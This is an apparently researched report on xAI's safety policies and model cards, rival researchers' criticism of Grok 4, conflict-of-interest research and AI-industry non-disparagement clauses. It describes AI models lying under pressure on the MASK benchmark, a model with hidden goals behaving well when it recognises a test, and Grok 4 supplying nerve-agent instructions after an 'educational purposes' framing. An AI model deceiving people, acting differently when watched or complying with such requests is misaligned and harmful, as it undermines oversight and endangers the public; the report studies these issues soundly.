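1. The tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
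2. The tester asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two answers.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure. Evasive answers, refusals and questions on which the model has no consistent belief do not count as dishonest. Grok 4's rate of 43% therefore does not mean that it was honest on the other 57% of questions. The older Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%.

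In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Researchers worry that a model with its own goals could behave well while people are watching, then cause a catastrophe by acting on those goals later. MASK tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which is closer to excessive obedience than to rebellion. A model with hidden goals would also have a strong reason to answer honestly on the test. xAI acknowledges part of this problem in the framework, warning that a system may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test, and MASK's question about mammoths at a zoo is easy to recognise as one.

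Stein-Perlman also thought 50% was far too high for any measure that did matter. If a company trains a model to do well on MASK, the score becomes a poorer guide to how honest the model is elsewhere.

xAI's choice has something to be said for it. A model that readily deceives people is harder to control whatever its motives, and xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The rule is also easy to check. But a model could pass by a wide margin and still be dangerous, so the critics are right that the rule offers little protection against catastrophe. When AI Lab Watch reposted the critique a week later, it noted that xAI had not replied.

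xAI also dropped the other example limits from the February draft. Grok 4 scored above five of the six for which the company published a result.

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60–71% | None |
| BioLP-bench (laboratory protocols) | 20% | 44–47% | None |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 87–88% | None |
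| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity) | 50% | 79% | None |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% | None |
| MASK (dishonesty) | Below 50% | 43% | Below 50% |

xAI kept only one limit from this list, the one that Grok 4 met, and did not explain why it dropped the others. This does not prove that xAI fitted its rules to the model. The numbers in the draft were only examples, and xAI may have meant them for models with safeguards on, whereas it ran the first five tests in the table with safeguards off.

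xAI also wrote in the framework that its protections were sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, but it offered no evidence. AI Lab Watch found this implausible and pointed to a report, published the same day, that xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. The leak did not involve model weights, so it does not refute the claim, but it reflects poorly on the company's security.

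### A model over the limit within eight days

On 28 August, eight days after the date on the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI's own rule required a rate below 50%.

In the card, xAI argued that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in the fields where a model could do the most harm. xAI did not acknowledge breaking its own rule. AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was "violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly".

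The rule has no exception for coding models. xAI might have appealed to another passage in the framework, under which the benefits of a release may sometimes outweigh the risk found by a particular benchmark. But the example in that passage is a model that xAI gives to trusted parties for cyber defence, and xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 to developers generally. xAI's argument about how people would use the model also fits poorly with a rule about loss of control, because a coding agent runs commands on real computers and so has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot.

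The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because xAI itself published the number that revealed the breach. If xAI had released this model without a safety report, as it did with Grok 4 in July, nobody outside the company could have discovered the breach.

### How soon later models got a card

xAI did not repeat the six-week silence. The Grok 4 Fast card followed in September 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November. For four of its main models, both the release date and the date of the card are on record.

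| Model | Release | Date of card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

The 28-day delay for Grok 4.20 is less certain than the others. The date of xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is firm, but the model's release date comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a blog post by the training company AI CERTs.

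Grok 4.5 was the first release after xAI went public as part of SpaceX, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained at the launch that the model had no model card and no safety benchmarks. The company published a card within the week, but a year after Grok 4 it had still been willing to launch a flagship model without one.

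The newer cards are also fuller. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) runs to more than 40 pages, against seven pages plus references for Grok 4. Much of the extra length advertises the model's coding and office skills, and SpaceXAI says the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. But when the company revised the card on 17 August, it clearly improved on the unannounced edit of August 2025 by listing the changes, including corrected results for hacking, self-harm and MASK.

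There is some outside evidence that the safeguards have improved too. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier*, published on 1 September 2026, reports an independent analysis by LatchBio in which Grok 4.6 was the strongest model at refusing disguised and hazardous biology tasks while still completing routine ones. xAI chose to publicise a favourable result, but LatchBio designed and ran the tests.

### The current framework

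xAI's December 2025 version, written to comply with a new California law, kept both numerical rules. Its framework of 30 June 2026 has neither. xAI now says it will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it requires this assessment before any public release. The framework covers four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the only chapter xAI signed.

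The new text is stricter in places. In August 2025, xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing criminal requests to prevent cyberattacks. It now treats cyberattacks as a core risk with their own tests and filters. But the new text mentions "thresholds" and "risk tiers" without giving a number for any of them. Readers can no longer catch xAI breaking its rule, as AI Lab Watch did in 2025, because they have no public figure to compare with a model's score.

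xAI still measures dishonesty with MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.67% and describes it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.6 scored 1.9%. Comparing these figures with Grok 4's 43% doesn't show how much more honest the models have become, because xAI now uses a modified version of MASK that does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, and it addresses one weakness of examples like the zoo.

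The loss of published numbers matters more in biology. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The model scored 67% on the Virology Capabilities Test. In August 2025, xAI described Grok 4's 60% on the text portion of the same test as superhuman, and such scores were a reason for its greatest concern. The 67% now falls below a threshold that the company has not made public. xAI may have good grounds for the higher threshold, such as better filters or evidence that the test overstates the danger, but it has not given them in the card or the framework.

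### Who works on safety at xAI

Very little is public about who works on safety at xAI. Hendrycks is an outside adviser. The framework makes unnamed "risk owners" responsible for each danger. In September 2025, AI Lab Watch believed that xAI had only a few safety staff, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team".

xAI was not among the five companies that answered the institute's survey, so the finding could partly reflect its silence. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the latest framework and the two newest cards. It had complained that xAI published no data on whether its models can automate AI research, and xAI has since done so. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to make itself run faster, and three of its changes now serve real users. But SpaceXAI presents this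 as an achievement, and the card gives no level of ability at which it would call for more caution.

### What the missing report cost xAI

Of the consequences for xAI, Microsoft's warning was the closest to a loss of customers. Microsoft told every buyer on Azure that Grok 4 was less safe than the alternatives, but it based the warning on its own tests and kept selling the model. Willison wrote in July 2025 that xAI would have to "do a lot better than this" if it wanted developers to build on Grok, citing the missing model card as one example. There is no count of developers who avoided Grok for that reason.

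The larger buyers and investors do not seem to have minded much. According to AgentWiki's *xAI Grok*, the US Department of Defense gave xAI a $200 million contract in the month of the launch, and the company raised $20 billion in 2026 against a target of $15 billion. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* shows that Google, a direct competitor, has offered the model to its cloud customers since 21 August 2026. By then, Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a leading index of model capability, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). xAI might have grown faster still with a better safety record, but these figures provide no evidence of that.

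No regulator is known to have penalised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. The Information cited Grok Code Fast 1 as an example of why California's new law mattered, since the law requires the largest developers to follow their own published policies. The law may have constrained xAI since then, but it applies to the whole industry and is not a punishment for Grok 4.

xAI's reputation suffered, but it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the missing safety report. The press criticized the omission, and so did researchers at rival companies, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who rebuked xAI publicly. xAI later received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, but the grade covered much more than the late report. In January 2026, the US children's media charity Common Sense Media rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk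 Assessment* (2026), citing the product's safety failures, poor age checks and poor content moderation. Grok's antisemitic posts, which came a day before the launch, drew much wider attention than the missing report.

Criticism may have led xAI to publish the Grok 4 model card sooner, in August 2025, though xAI never said so. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI mentions in the card that the results cover the versions of Grok 4 available to EU customers.

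## Researchers at rival companies criticise xAI and disclose where they work

In July 2025, within about a week of Grok 4's launch, two safety researchers at rival companies criticised xAI on X. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" on 13 July. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to post "since I work at a competitor" but that "it's not about competition". He called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Readers could check most of the facts in these posts, and those facts have held up well. Only xAI could confirm or refute the accusation that has held up worst, that it did nothing to assess Grok 4's safety.

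### The claims, one by one

Mowshowitz reprinted Barak's thread in full in *AI #125*. Nolan quoted Marks, as did Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. The table lists the factual claims and how a reader could test each one without trusting the speaker.

| Claim | Speaker | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
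| xAI published no system card or safety results for Grok 4 | Both | Look at xAI's website |
| Grok 4 gives advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Barak | Ask it, though judging the answers takes expertise |
| Grok's "companion mode" amplifies emotional dependence | Barak | Try the feature, though measuring its effect on users would take a study |
| It is unclear whether xAI did any safety training | Barak | No way to check from outside |
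| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish model cards with some evaluations | Barak | Look at their websites |
| DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes needs a jailbreak, and its weights are open while Grok's are not | Barak | Download R1 and test it |
| Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering political questions | Marks | Ask it such questions and watch what it searches for |
| Other major developers do something to assess safety before release and document it | Marks | Read their reports, though the testing itself is internal |
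| xAI does not | Marks | Look for the documents; only xAI knows about the testing |

The claim that Grok 4 had no model card was the easiest to check, and it remained true until 20 August. Willison, who did not work for a rival company, had already pointed this out on 10 July. xAI itself confirmed the claim about Musk's opinions. It said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

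Anyone willing to pay could also test Barak's claim about chemical weapons. Mowshowitz relayed the results of a pseudonymous tester who bought a $30 subscription and asked for instructions for making a nerve agent "for educational purposes". Grok 4 identified the request as dangerous and illegal, then researched it and produced several pages of detail. A reader without chemical training could see that the model had complied but could not tell whether the instructions would work. Tests like this also go out of date, because a company can change its model at any time. Someone who repeated this one in September might have been refused and wrongly concluded that Barak had exaggerated.

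His comparison with other companies is accurate but flattering to OpenAI, which he listed first. All four companies did publish model cards, but not always on time or for every model. That spring, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Marks was more careful on this point, conceding that Google and OpenAI also "have issues" with safety evaluations.

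It also helps to read the original posts because Al-Sibai's article wrongly counts DeepSeek among the companies that Barak praised for publishing model cards. He mentioned DeepSeek only to say that R1 sometimes refuses dangerous requests and that its weights are open.

Marks's claim went furthest beyond what he could know. He wrote that other companies "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", but that "xAI does not". He was right about the documentation. Hendrycks's reply and the August card make it very unlikely that xAI did no testing at all. Marks may have been right that it did none before the launch, but he had no evidence for that.

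In another post, Marks asked better questions: which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results "would seem to necessitate additional safeguards". The biology results in the August card justified his concern, which a researcher at a rival company could raise without knowing anything about xAI's internal work.

### Why a rival's word counts for less

A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, shares or loyalty, that could bias what a person says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes it as a divergence between someone's professional responsibilities and personal interests. The interest is often money, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) also counts goals such as power and status. Disclosure means telling the audience about the stake so that they can allow for it. Someone with a conflict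 of interest may be unbiased, or may be biased and still be right.

Barak had a stake, since some customers who abandon xAI will go to OpenAI, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. Barak wrote that his criticism was not about competition, and he may have been sincere. But the research Cain reviews suggests that conflicts of interest bias people mostly without their intending or noticing it. A reader who accepts Barak's word about his intentions therefore still doesn't know whether his job affected which facts alarmed him.

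The case for discounting what he wrote can be put in terms of probability. After hearing a claim, a reader should revise the odds that it is true as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance the speaker would say it if true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if false)

Suppose a reader initially gives the accusation a 50% chance of being true. If a rival would make it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing it raises that probability only to 60%. If the rival would make it regardless of whether it is true, the reader learns nothing. In a related 1982 economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, on which Cain builds, advice becomes more useful as the interests of the adviser and the recipient become more closely aligned.

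A rival's accusation is stronger evidence when it is easy to check. If a researcher wrote that xAI had published no card when it had, colleagues would find out within the hour. If that risk cuts the chance that the researcher would post the accusation if it were false from 60% to 5%, the same post raises the probability that it is true to about 95%. Readers can also check xAI's website without relying on the researcher at all, so it makes little sense to answer Barak's first complaint by saying that he works for OpenAI.

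This reply works for individual facts but not for the critics' verdicts, because a speaker can mislead by choosing which true statements to make. The verdicts "reckless" and "completely irresponsible" depend on how xAI compares with other companies, and a rival's employee chooses the terms of that comparison.

The writer Sarah Constantin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, distinguished two possible explanations for Grok's bad behaviour. Either xAI was careless, or nobody knows how to stop a model from behaving in surprising ways. If xAI was careless, market pressure and bad publicity may be enough to correct it, and other companies look better. If the problem is unsolved, the criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic too, so their researchers have a reason to prefer the first explanation. Mowshowitz thought both were true. Barak did hint at the wider problem when he called emotional dependence one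 of "the worst issues we currently have", where "we" seems to include his own employer.

Researchers at rival companies also know, as most critics do not, how much work it takes to test a model and write up the results, so they can tell when an omission is hard to excuse. Besides criticising xAI, Barak drew on that experience to argue that preventing today's smaller harms and preventing catastrophes "require exercising the same muscles", namely testing models, publishing the results, researching fixes and monitoring models after release. He argued that companies that do not practise now will be badly prepared for bigger risks. Readers can assess that argument on its merits, regardless of where Barak works.

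### What "I work at a competitor" leaves out

Nothing obliged Barak to mention his employer in the post itself, and many people would not have. But his disclosure didn't show how large his stake was. Employees of AI companies often hold shares as well as drawing a salary, and a researcher whose savings are mostly in one company has more at stake than a visitor on a fixed salary. Barak had a position at Harvard to return to, which should have made him less dependent on OpenAI than most of its staff. Finance has stricter rules, and US regulators require companies to disclose how much they pay their auditors for other work, because investors who know only that a payment exists can't judge how much it matters.

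Readers also could not tell from the disclosure whether Barak applies the same standard to every company. To find out, they would have to search his earlier posts for anything he wrote about GPT-4.1 in April 2025. That takes more work than checking xAI's website, and the search can still mislead, since an employee may object forcefully inside the company without mentioning it in public.

The most important omission is criticism of the researchers' own employers, the companies they know best and are least free to criticise. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after a year there, published his reflections in the same week. According to Mowshowitz, French-Owen wrote that many people at OpenAI were working on safety, more than outside critics might guess, but that most of their work "isn't published, and OpenAI really should do more to get it out there". This was a milder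 form of the fault for which Barak criticised xAI, and a current employee might have found it harder to post about.

Companies continued to criticise each other in 2026, often through their chief executives, whose employers were obvious. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the idea of advertising in chatbots, just as OpenAI was preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some AI companies had been negligent about the sexualisation of children by their models, but he did not name them. Most readers would have thought of xAI, whose Grok was then at the centre of a scandal over such images, but an accusation without a name is harder to check and gives the accused company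 no clear occasion to reply. The July 2025 posts by Barak and Marks were fairer in that respect, though they had less authority to speak for their companies.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Cain argues that disclosing a conflict of interest protects the audience only if they can estimate how far the conflict has influenced the speaker, they can correct for that influence, and the disclosure does no harm of its own. Psychologists have tested these conditions in experiments, mostly with advisers who give private advice for money, and the results are discouraging.

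Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran the best-known of these experiments with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and reported it in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The students valued six jars of coins, each worth between about $10 and $27. About half were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

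Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. For some of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large type on the advice form explaining how the adviser was paid. The advisers also privately recorded their honest estimates, for a small bonus, so the researchers could measure how much each one exaggerated. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

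| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators became more suspicious, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between it and their own estimates grew by less than $2.50. They made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings was at the edge of statistical significance.

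In the table, the average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, yet the estimators' errors were larger. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth, while individual estimates scattered more widely around it. Cain acknowledges this weakness and reports a second study that avoided it, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Average advice was about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

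The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence for strategic exaggeration is more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice once they knew the estimator would be on guard.

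Barak's situation differed from the advisers' in ways that mostly favour him. His readers could check xAI's website, while the estimators could not open the jar. The advisers were anonymous and faced no consequences for exaggerating, whereas Barak posted under his own name to an audience that included xAI's safety adviser. He also wasn't paid a fixed sum for each reader he persuaded. Strategic exaggeration therefore seems unlikely to benefit someone in his position, at least when it concerns facts.

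Moral licensing is harder to dismiss. A researcher who has just disclosed that he works for a competitor may feel entitled to write "completely irresponsible" where he would otherwise have written "disappointing". Readers can't tell from the thread whether that happened, because they don't know what Barak would have posted without the disclosure. The experiment gives them more reason to distrust the strength of his language than his factual claims.

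Even readers who distrust strong language may find it hard to ignore. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. The parallel is loose, because a word such as "reckless" isn't a number. But a reader who decides to set aside a rival's verdict may still be more influenced by it than they realise.

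### Pressure, expertise and overcorrection

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found a different way for disclosure to backfire. They recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with choosers. Each chooser picked one of two die-rolls, A or B, each offering a set of small prizes. A was clearly better, and 98% of people in an earlier trial preferred it. Some advisers would get a die-roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. The researchers told some of these advisers not to mention this and required the others to disclose in writing that they would benefit if the chooser picked B. The chooser then decided while the adviser watched.

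Disclosure raised the share of choosers with conflicted advisers who picked the worse option from 42% to 76%. They trusted the advice less but followed it more often, because they felt uncomfortable refusing someone who had just told them what he stood to gain. The pressure fell when choosers decided in private, could change their minds, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

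This result hardly applies to a public post. Barak's readers were not face to face with him, he was not asking them for a favour, and they could make up their minds about xAI without his finding out. Their situation had the features that reduced the pressure in the experiments.

A study of bloggers is closer to this case. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that when a blogger disclosed a conflict of interest, readers trusted the blogger's expertise more and found the post more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Similarly, when Barak says he works at a competitor, readers learn that he has a stake and that he knows the industry from the inside. His knowledge justifies some extra trust, but readers may forget to take his stake into account. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*,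 lists this effect and the pressure to comply among the main ways disclosure can work against the people it is supposed to help.

Audiences can also be too sceptical of people who disclose an interest. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or no one as the funder.

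The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they were more sceptical of industry-funded trials, even rigorous ones. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the NIH had funded an identical one. They also rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous than trials with the same methods that named no funder.

Like the readers who dismissed Barak because of where he worked, Kesselheim's doctors let the source of a claim affect their judgement of something they could see for themselves. But the doctors had a better excuse, because they couldn't rerun the trial, and a company that funds many trials may publish only the ones that turn out well. A reader who doubts that xAI had published a card can check in a minute. The study is a better guide to claims that take real effort to check, such as the one about chemical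 weapons. Readers may well give Barak's employer too much weight when judging those claims.

These experiments have mixed results, and Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn against trusting the most encouraging ones. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the speaker is lying on purpose. Loewenstein and colleagues likewise found that people discounted a conflicted adviser properly only under nearly ideal conditions, when they heard from an unconflicted adviser at the same time, knew which adviser was which, and saw that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

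Barak's readers could meet some of those conditions. Willison had made the same point about the missing card, and outside testers had published results on weapons advice. When independent people agree with a rival, readers can mostly disregard the rival's motives.

### Employees who criticise their own company

An employee who criticises their own company has the opposite incentives from Barak. They risk their pay, their shares and future jobs, so they have less reason to make a false accusation. But their claims are often harder to check because they rest on confidential information. Former employees can also have grudges, and some go on to work for a rival or to sell a book. Companies have sometimes made such criticism riskier with non-disparagement clauses, which forbid present or former employees from criticising them.

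OpenAI's non-disparagement terms were unusually severe. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not, and it released most former employees from the clause.

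A secret clause of this kind does more damage than an ordinary conflict of interest, because the public can't take it into account. Before May 2024, a reader might have taken the silence of former OpenAI staff to mean they had nothing bad to report, when some may have stayed silent to keep their shares.

A few weeks later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

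Six of the letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, but every one of them stated an employer. Barak could criticise xAI under his own name, while the OpenAI staff who wanted to warn about their own industry felt safer staying anonymous. Readers had to take the anonymous signatories' experience on trust, but the letter was mainly a set of requests, and a request for better protection doesn't need much proof.

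Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company's leaders. Meta relied on her 2017 severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks, without deciding whether the book was accurate. The book is mostly about Meta's executives and its dealings with governments and has little to do with testing AI models, but the case shows people leaving Meta's AI teams with similar agreements that the company is willing to enforce them.

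In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements also included non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. That October, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, candidates or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it uses for other matters must allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The disclosure requirement addresses the worst feature of OpenAI's old agreements. The policy doesn't define what counts as a safety concern, and Anthropic can rewrite this promise, like the rest of the policy. California has since given some AI employees legal protection when they report serious dangers.

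A former employee who is free to speak may still say little that is useful. In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and published a letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) noted that he referred to the company only vaguely and did not explain why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma was well placed to know what he was describing and had no obvious reason to invent it, but he made no claim that a reader could check. Barak had less motive to be candid, yet gave readers much more that they could check.

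Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has been more forthcoming. In Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview, he discussed how the company's commitments to safety testing had eroded. The host found him "very level headed and even handed", and at times even charitable to OpenAI. A former employee is more persuasive when he gives the company credit where it is due, much as Marks was when he admitted that xAI's rivals had faults. Such concessions don't prove an accusation, and a critic could use one as a tactic. But a critic gives something up by making one, and readers can usually check whether it is real.

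### Conflicts among paid assessors

Companies also pay outsiders to test their models. These assessors have a conflict of interest too, because they may depend on the company for money and nearly always depend on it for access. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the outside teams use their own methods.

According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's terms, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. OpenAI also reviews drafts before publication, but says it does so only to keep out proprietary or risky information, not to influence the conclusions.

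The rule on payment removes the crudest incentive, the one in the coin-jar experiment, where advisers earned more for a particular answer, but it does not remove the wish for repeat business. An assessor who publishes a damning report may be paid in full and still not be invited to test the next model. Cain describes the same problem among stock analysts who covered the energy company Enron. The analysts' employers hoped to win or keep business from the companies the analysts rated. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares.

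Draft review creates another problem, because readers can't see what the company asked an assessor to cut. "Proprietary or risky information" is a reasonable category, since a report on biological weapons could contain details that nobody should publish, but it is broad enough to cover an embarrassing result. An assessor could reduce the doubt by stating in the published report how much the company removed and whether this affected the conclusions.

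Loewenstein and colleagues worry that disclosure may displace stronger measures, such as eliminating the conflict of interest. To eliminate it for assessors, an industry fund or a government could pay for the tests, and someone other than the company could choose who carries them out. No comparable remedy exists for researchers like Barak, because they will always work for somebody. Their readers' best protection is to check what they can, and most of the criticism made in July 2025 could be checked.

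## Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek decline to sign or to publish

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign a European code of practice that most of its competitors accepted. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed that code and the Seoul commitments, but it has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, signed neither and has no published framework. Mistral has signed the most commitments of the three, but Meta has published much more than the other two about the dangers of its models.

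### Why Meta refused the EU code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Because the Act states them broadly, the EU had independent experts draft a more detailed guide, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and published it on 10 July. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them "more legal certainty".

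On 18 July, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

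Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, so his complaint about scope is hard to assess. It could be fair, because a code of this kind is supposed to explain duties already in the law, and if the experts added to them, signers would take on obligations that no parliament had approved. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that does not sign has to work out for itself what the Act requires and then persuade the regulator that it is right.

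Other companies signed despite misgivings. Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google warned at the time that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years, and the Commission had declined.

### What signers of the safety chapter promise

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

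A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and to assess each such model for the same four dangers that xAI's current framework covers, including weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It decides beforehand how much risk it would accept. Before offering the model in the EU, it sends a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents within days.

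Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but signers must give the full report to the AI Office rather than to the public. They must publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore keep every promise in the chapter while outsiders learned very little about its models.

### What refusing changes in law

The AI Act still applies to Meta, even though the company refused to sign the code. A statement by the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, published on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, describes the code as "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations. A company that chooses another way must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signers can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice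 confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

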